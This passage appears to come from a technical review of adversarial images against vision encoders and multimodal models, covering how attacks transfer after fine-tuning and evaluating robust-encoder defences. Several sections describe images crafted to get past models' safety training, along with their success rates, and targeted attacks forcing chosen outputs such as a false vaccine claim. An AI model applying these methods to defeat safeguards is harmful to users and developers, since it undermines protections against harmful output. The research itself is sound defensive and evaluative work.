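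The 2024 work on securely fine-tuning encoders asked what a developer could do about such perturbations. It built traffic-sign classifiers on ImageNet encoders and attacked them with two universal attacks, including the one from 2023. The developer's options all failed or cost too much accuracy:

- Nineteen ways of degrading the input image, such as blur, noise and JPEG compression, left the 2023 attack with a success rate above 40% even at the highest severity. Simulated fog and snow lowered clean accuracy by more than 50% on average at the lowest severity.
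- Removing 60% of the encoder's parameters lowered accuracy by nearly 30% but hardly weakened the attacks.
- Adversarial training of the final layer alone left average success above 50%.
- Distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the encoder's outputs, also left average success above 50%.

The distillation result is the most informative about transfer. The distilled networks learned from the encoder's outputs, so a network can acquire another's weakness by imitating it. However, the distilled networks were also less accurate on clean images, which may explain some of their errors under attack.

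The paper's own defence combines adversarial and ordinary fine-tuning. With encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, the defended classifiers kept an average accuracy of 65% to 87% across six tasks under the 2023 attack, depending on the pretraining method. The attacker in these tests had only the public encoder, so the figures measure resistance to transferred images. An attacker with the defended model's weights would probably lower accuracy further.

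The attacks of 2023 and 2024 aimed to cause any wrong answer. In May 2026, Lei and colleagues reported a targeted version. The attacker picks a target image and trains a network to perturb any other image so that its encoder vectors nearly match the target's. The attack succeeds if the classifier built on the encoder gives the perturbed image and the target the same label. Lei and colleagues took ResNet-18 encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 from the public library solo-learn, built STL10 classifiers on them, and tested the attack with the encoder frozen and with it fine-tuned. The table gives the percentage of targeted attacks that succeeded when the attacker used CIFAR-10 images.

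| Pretraining method | Encoder frozen | Encoder fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 100.00 | 99.96 |
| SimCLR | 100.00 | 99.95 |
| NNCLR | 99.80 | 97.71 |
| ReSSL | 98.93 | 70.65 |
| SwAV | 100.00 | 99.93 |
| VIbCReg | 100.00 | 100.00 |

Fine-tuning made almost no difference for five of the six encoders. But CIFAR-10 and STL10 share nine of their ten classes, so the encoders had little to relearn. The choice of encoders also favours the attack. Lei and colleagues attacked ten encoders with frozen weights, and the six they fine-tuned exclude the three on which the attack had done worst on this task, with success rates of 73%, 74% and 88%.

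The same paper tested transfer between encoders with the same architecture and training data but different pretraining methods. Success rates ranged from 3.6% to 99.9%. Attacks made on the SwAV encoder hardly ever worked on the VIbCReg encoder, while those made on SimCLR almost always worked on SwAV. Sharing an architecture and training data therefore doesn't guarantee transfer. Attacks transferred more reliably between encoders that shared starting weights, where the lowest success rate on a fine-tuned encoder was 70.65%.

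Lei and colleagues also attacked CLIP with a ViT-B/32 image encoder and reached 68% to 100%, depending on the task and the attacker's images. They did not fine-tune CLIP. All of these experiments use a classifier or image search, so none shows what happens to a model that answers in text.

### Qwen2-VL before and after fine-tuning

In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the grey-box test on a multimodal model. They made adversarial images on Alibaba's public Qwen2-VL, without using the weights of its fine-tuned versions or querying them, and then tried the images on those versions. The images were meant to get past the model's safety training. For the test set, they used AdvBench, a standard collection of 520 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained an opening phrase the attacker had chosen and no words of refusal.

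For their main test, they fine-tuned the model on 3,927 examples that teach it to reason about safety and refuse harmful requests. They made four versions, training different parts of the model in each. The table gives the success rates (%) of plain PGD images for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Budget | Base model | Language model trained | Language model and projector trained | Language model and encoder trained | All weights trained |
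|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 84.68 | 41.15 | 42.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 32/255 | 96.86 | 53.53 | 52.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 64/255 | 97.18 | 70.83 | 65.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No limit | 98.78 | 43.14 | 46.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When fine-tuning left the encoder frozen, the images kept about half of their effect at a perturbation budget of 16/255. In the version where only the language model changed, it received the same image vectors as in the base model, so the whole loss came from how the new language model responded to them. Training the projector as well changed the result by less than 6 points at any budget. When fine-tuning updated the encoder, no image worked, even with no limit on the perturbation. The 2-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern, with success rates at 16/255 of 80% on the base model, 24% to 30% with a frozen encoder and 0% with an updated one.

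Removing the limit on the perturbation raised success slightly on the base model but lowered it on the versions with a frozen encoder, from 71% or 65% to less than 50%. A looser limit can weaken a transfer attack because the search optimizes the image only for the base model, and with more freedom it can exploit details of that model that fine-tuning has changed.

The zeros are harder to interpret because the fine-tuning data taught refusal. All four versions had this training, but images still worked on the two with frozen encoders, so refusal training of the language model isn't enough to explain the zeros. In the other two versions, the encoder was also trained on the safety data and may have learned to produce vectors that make a suspicious image easier to recognise. Fine-tuning on medical scans or product photographs wouldn't teach it to do that.

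PGD images made on the base model also failed against the fully fine-tuned model under a looser measure. Wang and colleagues asked the model to continue pieces of text, with no opening phrase to reproduce, and had an automatic classifier rate the continuations. The classifier rated 15.1% of them as toxic without an attack and between 8.2% and 11.1% with the images, so the strict scoring rule isn't the only reason for the zeros.

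Another test fine-tuned only the language model on OmniAlign-V, a general dataset of 205,000 image-question pairs. This fine-tuning had no safety purpose, but even without an attack, it raised the share of harmful requests the model answered without refusing from 0.38% to 45.38%. With PGD images made at 16/255, that share rose to 91.03%, although the attacker's chosen opening appeared in only 3.53% of the answers.

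Wang and colleagues infer from the gap between 3.53% and 91.03% that most of these successes come from weakened safety training, not the image. Weakened safety training explains the 45% but not the rise to 91%. The images apparently kept much of their effect on the new model and lost only their control over its exact words. Testing harmless but unusual images would show how much of the rise is due to the attack.

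The results for the two datasets also make it doubtful that refusal training was the main obstacle. Under the strict scoring rule, the images worked 41.15% of the time on the language model trained to refuse, but 3.53% of the time on the one trained on general data. The general dataset is more than fifty times as large, so it may have changed the model's usual wording more. That would weaken an attack that depends on particular words, regardless of what the data taught about safety.

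The zeros also come from only one attack method. Another attack, designed to tolerate changes in the weights and combined with added text, succeeded 86.54% of the time on the fully fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, and 17.69% without the text. On a version fully fine-tuned on the general data, it succeeded 91.15% of the time with the text and 52.50% without it. Refusal training therefore made this attack less successful, particularly when it relied on the image alone. The attack could change the image without limit, so the bottom row of the table is the fair comparison.

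No experiment has yet tested whether an image made on the base model to cause a wrong description still works after a developer fine-tunes the encoder and language model on harmless data. This is the case most relevant to ordinary users. Wang and colleagues measured safety failures, and the encoder studies measured classification. If the encoder is frozen during fine-tuning, such an image should transfer well, since the description would depend on the same distorted vectors.

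### Safety-breaking images and unrelated models

Images made to bypass one model's safeguards have mostly failed on models with a different base model. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues found that their images worked on the models used to make them but had little or no effect on any other, even when they made an image against eight different models at once. Transfer improved when those models were highly similar to each other. Rando and colleagues also found no transfer in 2024, in tests on Meta's Chameleon models, which process images and text together from the start.

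Wang and colleagues found the same limit. The images from their stronger attack on Qwen2-VL transferred poorly to OpenAI's GPT-4o and to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family. A developer's successive models can share a name and general design but differ in pretraining, so an old public version may be a poor substitute for a new one.

These failures surprised researchers because adversarial images were well known to transfer between classifiers, and text written to get past one language model's safety training often works on another. Three teams searched for a transferable image using different methods and models and got similar results, though this doesn't prove that none exists.

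### Altered images that change other models' descriptions

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, had the less demanding goal of causing any wrong description. They made their images on CLIP encoders without using the gradients or weights of the models under test. Each attack ran for 100 PGD steps at a nominal budget of 8/255. For captions, they used photographs from Flickr30k and asked each model to describe the image in one sentence. Another multimodal model judged whether the attack had succeeded.

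The table gives success rates in per cent for the paper's own method and two earlier ones: the encoder attack of Cui and colleagues, and VT-Attack, which targets the encoder's output tokens. For the open models, the attacker used one CLIP encoder. This worked less well on the commercial models, for which the attacker used three CLIP encoders together and varied the input during the search.

| Model tested | CLIP encoders attacked | Cui and colleagues | VT-Attack | Grounding-Driven Attack |
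|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 1 | 41.8 | 46.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1 | 24.2 | 31.4 | 39.0 |
| InternVL3 | 1 | 24.6 | 31.6 | 41.2 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 52.0 | 64.3 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 45.6 | 58.5 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 59.0 | 63.7 | 81.7 |

The commercial models faced a stronger attack than the open ones, so they were not necessarily easier to fool. All three methods worked at least as well on GPT-5.4 as on the older GPT-4o, or no more than a point worse, so the newer model shows no sign of better resistance. LLaVA was the easiest open model to mislead, probably because its encoder is a CLIP model of the same design as the one attacked.

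It is less clear how much of each success rate is due to the attack. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each caption matched the original photograph, using the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the two. On LLaVA, a method borrowed from attacks on image classifiers left the average similarity almost unchanged (0.3153, compared with 0.3151 for unaltered images), yet the judge counted 17.6% of its attacks as successful. Some of these captions may really have been wrong, but the judge probably also counts harmless changes of wording. A control that adds random noise to the images would measure how often this happens.

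The stronger methods clearly did more than reword captions. Zhang and colleagues' own attack lowered the average CLIP similarity on LLaVA by 6%, to 0.2971. CLIP similarities vary over a narrow range, so a 6% fall may not be small, but it's hard to say how much of the content survived without a score for captions of unrelated photographs.

The budget is also less strict than it looks. The new attack perturbs the parts of the image that a short caption mentions more than the background. According to the paper's formula, 8/255 is the average limit over all pixels, so the limit at a single pixel can be higher. If the caption mentions one object that fills a fifth of the picture, and the attack weights all of the object's pixels equally, background pixels can change by up to 1.6 levels and the object's pixels by up to 33.6. The older methods had to stay within eight levels everywhere, so part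 of the new method's advantage may come from larger changes where they matter most. Still, the older methods changed the descriptions of all three commercial models in 37% to 64% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues also examined why encoder attacks lose strength on other models. They identified the 20% of image patches that received the most attention in CLIP ViT-L/14 and the 20% that received the most in LLaVA as it generated its answer, then divided the number of patches on both lists by the number on either. The result was 0.112, about what chance would produce, since two random selections of 20% would share 4% of all patches and cover 36% between them, a ratio of 0.111. Patches chosen for their relevance to a caption overlapped with LLaVA's about twice as much, at 0.223. Attention is only a rough guide to which pixels affect an answer, but this greater overlap may explain why attacks guided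 by a caption transfer better.

These findings are compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' failed attempts to transfer attacks between models. As in attacks on a single model, almost any large shift in the image vectors will spoil a description. To get past safety training, the image has to push a language model towards behaviour it was trained to avoid, and a different model may respond differently to the same push. The same contrast appeared in the fine-tuned Qwen2-VL, where transferred images mostly prevented refusals but rarely produced the chosen words.

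### Shared data and internal representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, October 2025) proposes a general explanation for these differences. Attacks on data that all models receive in the same form, such as the words of a prompt, can transfer, but attacks on a model's internal representations, the vectors it computes between input and output, transfer only if the two models arrange those vectors similarly.

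The argument starts with two networks that give the same output for every input. The first turns an input x into a vector φ(x) of length H and multiplies it by a fixed vector of weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second model uses the vector Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so both models give the same output. Any change to the input therefore changes both outputs by the same amount, and the attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds the same vector δ to each model's internal representation, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ).

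For example, let H be 2, w = (1, 0) and δ = (0.1, 0). The first output rises by 0.1. If Q rotates vectors by 90 degrees, Qδ is (0, 0.1), and the second output doesn't change.

In high dimensions, a random rotation almost always makes the attack useless. Gupta and colleagues show that when the attacker chooses the best δ for the first network, the effect on the second averages zero, and its typical size is about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first, where H is the dimension. For H = 4,096, that is 1.2%, and half the time the change goes in the wrong direction. They describe the harm as falling exponentially with the dimension, but by their own formula only the chance of a large effect falls that fast, while the average size falls as 1/√H.

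Gupta and colleagues then tested the idea on classifiers. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting points, and looked for a single perturbation that would cause 20 images of one class to be classified as another. Perturbations of the input worked about as well on other networks as on the ones used to make them, while perturbations of the internal layers mostly failed to transfer. But the smallest limit on the input perturbations was 0.25, or about 64/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that size can contain visible features of the target class, which any good classifier would recognise. The experiment therefore supports the distinction between input and internal perturbations, but doesn't show that it holds for changes too small to notice. Earlier work on classifiers had already found that input changes that small can transfer.

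The results on language models are the most relevant to fine-tuning. Attacks on internal representations hardly ever transferred between independently developed models, but they transferred consistently between 13 versions of a single 3-billion-parameter Llama model, made by fine-tuning it on three datasets and saving it at intervals. Fine-tuning had changed the model's weights but left its internal representations almost unchanged. When Gupta and colleagues compared the models' internal vectors for the same texts, the average cosine similarity was above 0.9 for every pair of fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for independent models.

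Gupta and colleagues argue that in a model with an attached encoder, only text is data for the language model, and an image acts like a change to its internal vectors. Without this distinction, the theory would predict that adversarial images transfer, because every model receives pixels as data. In support, they report that safety-breaking text transferred between multimodal models on which images had failed, although its success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across target models. They also found that the projector's output vectors for the same image were dissimilar in every pair of models they could compare.

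The weakness in this argument is that it treats an image as data in a classifier but as an internal representation in a multimodal model, although the attacker changes pixels in both cases. The proof covers networks that compute the same function, which two multimodal models don't. The attacks may fail to transfer simply because different encoders and projectors respond differently to the same small change in pixels.

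One experiment by Gupta and colleagues fits the theory only with some adjustment. Attacks applied directly to the vectors after the projector transferred to other models, even though the image vectors at that point were dissimilar. The researchers conclude that the language models behind the projectors are similar enough to respond alike, and that the projector prevents attacks on the image itself from transferring. So transfer depends on whether the next part of each model uses the vectors in a similar way, which comparing the vectors for ordinary images may not reveal.

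Zhang and colleagues' attacks succeeded on commercial models, which is evidence against a general rule that image attacks don't transfer. Transfer may instead have a narrower limit, if unrelated encoders represent a picture's content similarly enough for an attacker to disturb that content, but not similarly enough to carry a precise instruction to the language model. Gupta and colleagues tested safety-breaking attacks on multimodal models, so their experiments don't show whether transfer fails in general or only for precise instructions.

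For fine-tuned models, the account implies that images should transfer as long as fine-tuning preserves the arrangement of the vectors. The Qwen2-VL results only partly support this. The small effect of training the projector is consistent with it, because a projector that starts from its old weights can stay close to them. The zeros after encoder training are not, unless that training rearranged the encoder's vectors much more than fine-tuning rearranged those of the Llama models. Wang and colleagues didn't report the similarity between the encoders before and after fine-tuning, which would be simple to measure and could show whether this happened.

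The account's image experiments also cover only models that connect a separate encoder to a language model through a projector, not models such as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, in which the language model processes image patches itself. The mathematical argument assumes that the two networks' internal vectors differ only by a rotation, but real networks also differ in what they have learned.

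## Does adversarial fine-tuning of the vision encoder protect the whole model?

Replacing a multimodal model's vision encoder with an adversarially fine-tuned version makes the whole model more robust, even without retraining the projector or the language model. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked LLaVA's image captioning at a budget of 4/255, which they had also used to train their encoder. LLaVA kept about 40% of its CIDEr score with that encoder and less than 3% with standard CLIP. The protection is partial and shrinks quickly as the attacker's budget grows. The fine-tuned encoder also lowers the caption score on unaltered images by about a tenth.

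### One encoder for many models

An attacker who changes only the image can affect the language model only through the encoder's output. If that output barely changes under attack, the language model receives nearly the same input, so its answer is unlikely to change. Many models also use the same frozen CLIP encoder, so a single robust version could protect all of them, provided its output on clean images stays close to what their projectors and language models were trained on.

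Training the encoder alone takes little compute. Schlarmann and colleagues made two passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million images. Each image required ten PGD steps and one more gradient computation for the weight update, for a total of about 28 million gradient computations. OpenAI trained CLIP with 32 passes through 400 million images, or 12.8 billion computations, so the extra training adds about 0.2%.

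### TeCoA: matching images to labels under attack

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) introduced the first such method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. It uses CLIP as a classifier and keeps the vectors of the class captions fixed. If φ is the image encoder, ψ the text encoder and tₖ the caption for ImageNet class k, the score of an image z for that class is:

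fₖ(z) = cos( φ(z), ψ(tₖ) )

The loss is the usual one for a classifier, where y is the correct class:

L_TeCoA(z, y) = − log( exp f_y(z) / Σₖ exp fₖ(z) )

The rest is Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, with PGD choosing the perturbed image z and the developer updating only φ.

CLIP multiplies the cosine similarities by a large factor before computing probabilities. Suppose the factor is 100, the only classes are "dog" and "cat", and a photograph of a dog scores 0.25 for "dog" and 0.20 for "cat". The probability of "dog" is 99.3%, and the loss is 0.007. If an attack changes the scores to 0.21 and 0.23, the probability falls to 11.9% and the loss rises to 2.13. Training then moves the perturbed image's vector back towards the dog caption's vector.

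Schlarmann and colleagues point out two problems with using a TeCoA encoder inside a multimodal model. The training compares images only with the captions of ImageNet's classes, so it can distort the vectors for images of things that ImageNet doesn't cover. The loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length, so training could double the length of one image's vector and halve another's without changing the loss. A multimodal model uses the vectors at their actual length, so it would then receive input unlike its training data.

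### FARE: holding embeddings in place

Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) to avoid both problems. They keep a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_Org, and train a second copy, φ, with this loss:

L_FARE(φ, x) = max over z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖ φ(z) − φ_Org(x) ‖²

For each image x, the frozen encoder computes the target φ_Org(x). PGD searches the allowed region for the image z whose vector φ(z) is farthest from that target, and the weight update moves φ(z) closer to the target. The loss requires no labels or captions. The allowed region includes x itself, so if the loss were zero, φ would also give every clean training image the same vector as the original CLIP does.

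FARE also penalises changes in the vector's length. If the original vector is (3, 4) and the new one is (6, 8), the cosine similarity with any caption is the same, so the TeCoA loss doesn't change. The two vectors are 5 apart, so the FARE loss is at least 25.

Schlarmann and colleagues trained encoders with both methods at 2/255 and 4/255. The number in a name such as FARE-4 is the training budget in units of 1/255. On 500 ImageNet images, they measured the average squared distance of each encoder's vectors from the original CLIP vectors. For clean images, the distance was 47.6 with FARE-4 and 292.7 with TeCoA-4. Under 100 steps of APGD at 4/255, it was 81.9 with FARE-4, 335.0 with TeCoA-4 and 903.8 with standard CLIP.

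The exact form of the distance matters little. A smaller CLIP encoder performed almost identically when trained with the sum of absolute differences instead of the squared distance.

### What the bound on cosine similarity guarantees

Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that an encoder whose vectors stay close to CLIP's must keep similar cosine similarities with captions. For an image x and a caption t, write u for the original vector φ_Org(x) and v for the fine-tuned vector φ(x). Then:

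| cos(v, ψ(t)) − cos(u, ψ(t)) | ≤ min( 2/‖u‖, 2/‖v‖ ) · ‖v − u‖

The proof first scales u, v and the caption's vector to length 1. The change in cosine similarity is then the inner product of the caption's vector with the difference between the two scaled image vectors, so it can't exceed the length of that difference. Dividing both image vectors by ‖u‖ leaves them ‖v − u‖/‖u‖ apart. Rescaling v/‖u‖ to length 1 moves it by at most the same amount, which gives the factor of 2. Swapping u and v gives the other term in the minimum.

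If u has length 20 and v lies 1 away from it, no caption's similarity can change by more than 0.1. If the image originally scored 0.30 for "dog" and 0.05 for "cat", those scores could at worst become 0.20 and 0.15, and the classifier would still output "dog". If the original scores were 0.30 and 0.15, the bound would not rule out a wrong answer.

The bound is loose for real encoders. FARE-4's average squared distance on clean images is 47.6, so a typical distance is about 6.9. At that distance, the bound keeps the possible change below 0.1 only if one of the two vectors is longer than 138.

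The theorem compares two encoders on the same image, so it concerns clean accuracy, not attacks. The same algebra would apply to a perturbed image z if someone knew the greatest distance any allowed z could reach. PGD and APGD only find a lower bound on that distance, so the theorem doesn't certify robustness. It also doesn't show how a language model will respond to a slightly shifted vector.

Another gap between the theorem and LLaVA is that the FARE loss covers only the class token, whereas LLaVA reads the patch tokens from the encoder's second-to-last layer. Schlarmann and colleagues found in early experiments that including all tokens in the loss needed more memory and brought no improvement. The patch tokens therefore gain stability only as a side effect, and measuring how much requires attacking the complete model.

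### Results in LLaVA

Schlarmann and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5, left the rest of the model unchanged, and attacked the model with the APGD ensemble. The table gives CIDEr scores for COCO captions and percentage accuracy for VQAv2.

| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
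| TeCoA-2 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE-2 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE-4 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

All four encoders make a large difference. FARE's advantage over TeCoA is clearest on clean images, where FARE-4 scores 14 points higher on captions and 5 points higher on questions. Under attack, FARE-4 is also better at captions, but the two methods are about equal on VQAv2, where a sample of 500 questions leaves an error of about 2 points. FARE-2 sometimes does worse than TeCoA-2. On 13 image classification datasets that neither encoder had trained on, with perturbations of 4/255, FARE-2 averaged 20.5% and TeCoA-2 averaged 27.0%.

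Robust encoders stopped nearly all targeted attacks at these budgets. Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000 steps of APGD to try to make the model output each of six chosen texts, including a false claim about vaccines and a link to a website, on 25 images per text. With standard CLIP, all 150 attacks succeeded, even at 2/255. At 4/255, none succeeded with FARE-4 or TeCoA-4, while 2.0% succeeded with FARE-2 and 3.3% with TeCoA-2. Zero successes in 150 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

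The FARE-4 encoder also protected LLaVA against adversarial images made using the original model. On COCO, these images cut LLaVA's CIDEr score to 3.1 with the standard CLIP encoder, but the score on the same images was 105.3 with FARE-4. Developers shouldn't rely on this, because the robust encoders are also public and an attacker can compute new images on them.

The gain was smaller for images meant to get past LLaVA's safety training. With standard CLIP, the model gave harmful answers to 12 of 40 prompts without an attack and to 24 under an attack at 16/255. With FARE-4, it gave harmful answers to 13 and 15. At 64/255, far beyond the training budget, it gave 36 harmful answers with standard CLIP and 23 with FARE-4. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness.

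### Sim-CLIP, AdPO and the June 2026 retest

Later methods also train only the encoder but change the loss. Hossain and Imteaj's *Sim-CLIP* (2024) is a siamese method, which passes a clean image and its perturbed version through the same encoder and trains it to make the two outputs more similar. Liu, Gui and colleagues' *AdPO* (2025) uses preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. The encoder learns to favour correct outputs on clean images and to reject the outputs that adversarial images produce. The aim is to lose less performance on clean images than FARE does.

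In June 2026, Malik and colleagues retested several of these encoders in LLaVA-1.5 against perturbations of up to 8/255, twice the limit used in training. They retrained FARE-4 and Sim-CLIP-4 on images of 336 × 336 pixels, the usual size for LLaVA-1.5, because the original versions were trained at 224 × 224. The table gives CIDEr scores for COCO and Flickr30k and percentage accuracy for the rest. "Attacked" scores were measured under the APGD ensemble at 8/255.

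| Dataset | CLIP, clean | FARE-4, clean | Sim-CLIP-4, clean | CLIP, attacked | FARE-4, attacked | Sim-CLIP-4, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 121.30 | 108.69 | 106.80 | 1.63 | 17.91 | 14.96 |
| Flickr30k | 79.37 | 66.42 | 64.45 | 0.54 | 8.15 | 7.39 |
| VQAv2 | 75.46 | 67.10 | 65.08 | 0 | 19.12 | 21.76 |
| OK-VQA | 56.32 | 52.40 | 53.04 | 0 | 8.08 | 12.80 |
| VizWiz | 43.55 | 43.65 | 42.49 | 0 | 23.91 | 13.15 |
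| TextVQA | 42.86 | 31.00 | 24.86 | 0 | 5.66 | 4.74 |

On COCO, FARE-4 raised the score under attack from 1.63 to 17.91 and lowered the clean score by 12.6 points. Under attack, the model kept about a sixth of its clean score, so most of its captions were probably poor. The measured score depends heavily on the attack, since a single APGD run at the same budget would have given 48.55. Neither FARE nor Sim-CLIP is clearly more robust, because FARE did much better on VizWiz and Sim-CLIP did somewhat better on OK-VQA.

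Malik and colleagues also found that AdPO beat FARE-4 on both clean and attacked images, but the ensemble still broke both methods to a similar degree. Targeted attacks on a model with FARE-4 had failed at 4/255 in the 2024 tests, but they mostly succeeded at 8/255. A robust encoder like this offers reasonable protection against attacks at its training budget, but much less at twice that budget.

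### What the model loses on clean images

The loss of clean accuracy varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of image. Fine-tuning with FARE-4 lowered the encoder's classification accuracy from 99.3% to 96.0% on STL-10, which has ten broad object classes, and raised it by a point on Caltech101. On flower species, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.1%. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, it fell from 62.6% to 18.3%, not far above the 10% that guessing would give. The encoder hadn't trained on any of these images.

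FARE trains the encoder to preserve its original output on ImageNet photographs, but the loss doesn't constrain its output on the satellite images or medical scans that a specialized multimodal model may be fine-tuned to handle. Developers could run FARE on images from their own field, since it needs no labels. Schlarmann and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, applying it after a model is fully trained if training has changed the encoder. The frozen copy would then be the model's own fine-tuned encoder instead of OpenAI's. This may be the most useful variant for private models.

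LLaVA also makes more mistakes about which objects are in a picture when it uses a robust encoder. On POPE, which asks whether a given object is present, the F1 score (which combines missed objects and false reports) fell from 84.5 with standard CLIP to 76.3 with FARE-4 and 72.2 with TeCoA-4. Malik and colleagues measured a similar fall for FARE-4, from 86.4 to 77.1. LLaVA also reads text less accurately, as the 12-point drop on TextVQA shows. Letters consist of thin strokes, and an encoder that learns to ignore small pixel changes may miss some of them.

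ScienceQA, a set of illustrated school science questions, is a weak test of whether FARE leaves a model's reasoning intact. Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that FARE does so because accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 62.3%. But Cui and colleagues' attack lowered LLaVA's accuracy on ScienceQA by less than 3 points while ruining its captions, which suggests that the model can answer many of the questions from the text.

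### Adversarial fine-tuning with LoRA

A developer who adapts CLIP to a task can combine adversarial training with that adaptation. Ghiasvand and colleagues do this in AdvCLIP-LoRA, which trains LoRA matrices A and B in CLIP's image and text encoders on at most 16 labelled images per class. The objective has the same form as Mądry and colleagues' but leaves the original weights W₀ fixed:

min over A, B of max over δ in Δ of f(W₀ + BA, δ)

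Here f is the loss and Δ is the set of allowed perturbations. Each iteration takes one gradient step on δ to increase the loss, projects δ back into Δ, and then takes one step on A and B to decrease the loss. In Ghiasvand and colleagues' printed algorithm, all images in a batch share the same δ, which carries over from one iteration to the next. A shared perturbation takes less computation than a separate PGD attack on each image, but it is a weaker attack to train against.

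The paper includes a proof that the algorithm converges to a point where the gradient of the worst-case loss has length at most ε (a tolerance here, not the perturbation budget) in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε². The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and strongly concave in δ, so it has a single peak in the allowed region that one search can find. A deep network's loss doesn't satisfy this assumption. The proof also shows only that training converges, and it could converge to a point where the worst-case loss is still high.

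Ghiasvand and colleagues report that AdvCLIP-LoRA is significantly more robust to FGSM and PGD than ordinary LoRA fine-tuning across eight datasets and two encoder sizes, with little loss of clean accuracy. With 16 images per class on the smaller encoder, its clean accuracy is comparable to that of undefended methods and higher than that of earlier methods that train robust text prompts, some of which do worse than CLIP without fine-tuning. The comparison with undefended methods makes AdvCLIP-LoRA look slightly better than it is, because all of them also gain accuracy from learning the task.

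These results are for CLIP used as a classifier on one task. Like TeCoA, AdvCLIP-LoRA trains the encoder to match images to a fixed set of labels and doesn't keep the embeddings close to the original ones, so there is no reason to expect LLaVA to work well with the resulting encoder unless a developer retrains the projector.

### Robustness in the earliest layers

TeCoA and FARE update every layer of the encoder, but in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found evidence that most of the robustness comes from changes in the first few layers.

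They first compared standard CLIP with its robust versions, layer by layer, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For a set of n images, each layer gives an n × n table of inner products between the images' vectors, which records which images the layer treats as alike. CKA measures how well two such tables agree, on a scale from 0 to 1:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L) )

K and L are the tables for the two layers. HSIC(K, L) centres both tables, multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. Rotating or uniformly rescaling a layer's vectors doesn't affect the score. The first block of the robust encoders resembled no layer of standard CLIP, but the first block of standard CLIP resembled roughly the third to sixth blocks of the robust encoders. Robust encoders apparently extract edges and textures a few layers later than standard CLIP does.

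In their main experiment, Nie and colleagues replaced parts of standard CLIP with the matching parts of FARE, starting at the image input and working inwards. They attacked each hybrid with AutoAttack at 4/255 on Caltech256. Standard CLIP classified 0% of the attacked images correctly. Replacing only the embedding layer, which turns each patch of pixels into a vector, raised accuracy to 55.0%. Also replacing the attention part of the first block raised it to 80.7%, and further replacements added little.

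On ImageNet, replacing the early layers raised robustness and lowered clean accuracy. On flower species, which FARE wasn't trained on, robustness and clean accuracy both fell as more of the later layers came from FARE. Nie and colleagues conclude that the later layers overfit to ImageNet during adversarial fine-tuning. This overfitting would also explain part of FARE's large losses on flowers and satellite images.

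Nie and colleagues propose two mechanisms. First, FARE's embedding layer responds more strongly to broad shapes and less to fine detail than CLIP's does, so it filters out some of the pixel-level noise from a perturbation. Second, after fine-tuning, the output of the first attention block barely depends on its input. Its output for a plain white image has an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with its outputs for 500 random photographs, compared with 0.37 in standard CLIP. Nie and colleagues suggest that the block attends to white areas because small perturbations hardly affect them. This suggestion is speculative, since an attacker can darken a white pixel by four levels just as easily as a grey one.

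R-Adapt is a defence based on these findings. It freezes standard CLIP, blurs the input slightly and mixes the output of the first attention block with a fixed set of vectors. In the simplest version, the vectors replace the attention output, so information about the image gets past the block only through the skip connection. A trained version, R-Adapt⁺, learns the vectors from 2,000 adversarial images. Over 16 datasets, it averaged 67.0% accuracy on clean images and 57.2% under the APGD part of AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 56.2% and 52.8% for FARE.

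The attacks in this study were probably too weak. FARE lost only 3.4 points under attack, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues saw its average fall from 61.1% to 32.4% at the same budget, on a largely overlapping set of datasets. Blurring alone raised accuracy on Caltech256 from 0% to 57.5%, even though an attacker can take the gradient through a blur and search for smoother perturbations. The simplest version of R-Adapt also scored lower under plain PGD (39.2%) than under APGD (48.4%), which is normally the stronger attack, so the APGD figure overstates robustness by at least 9 points.

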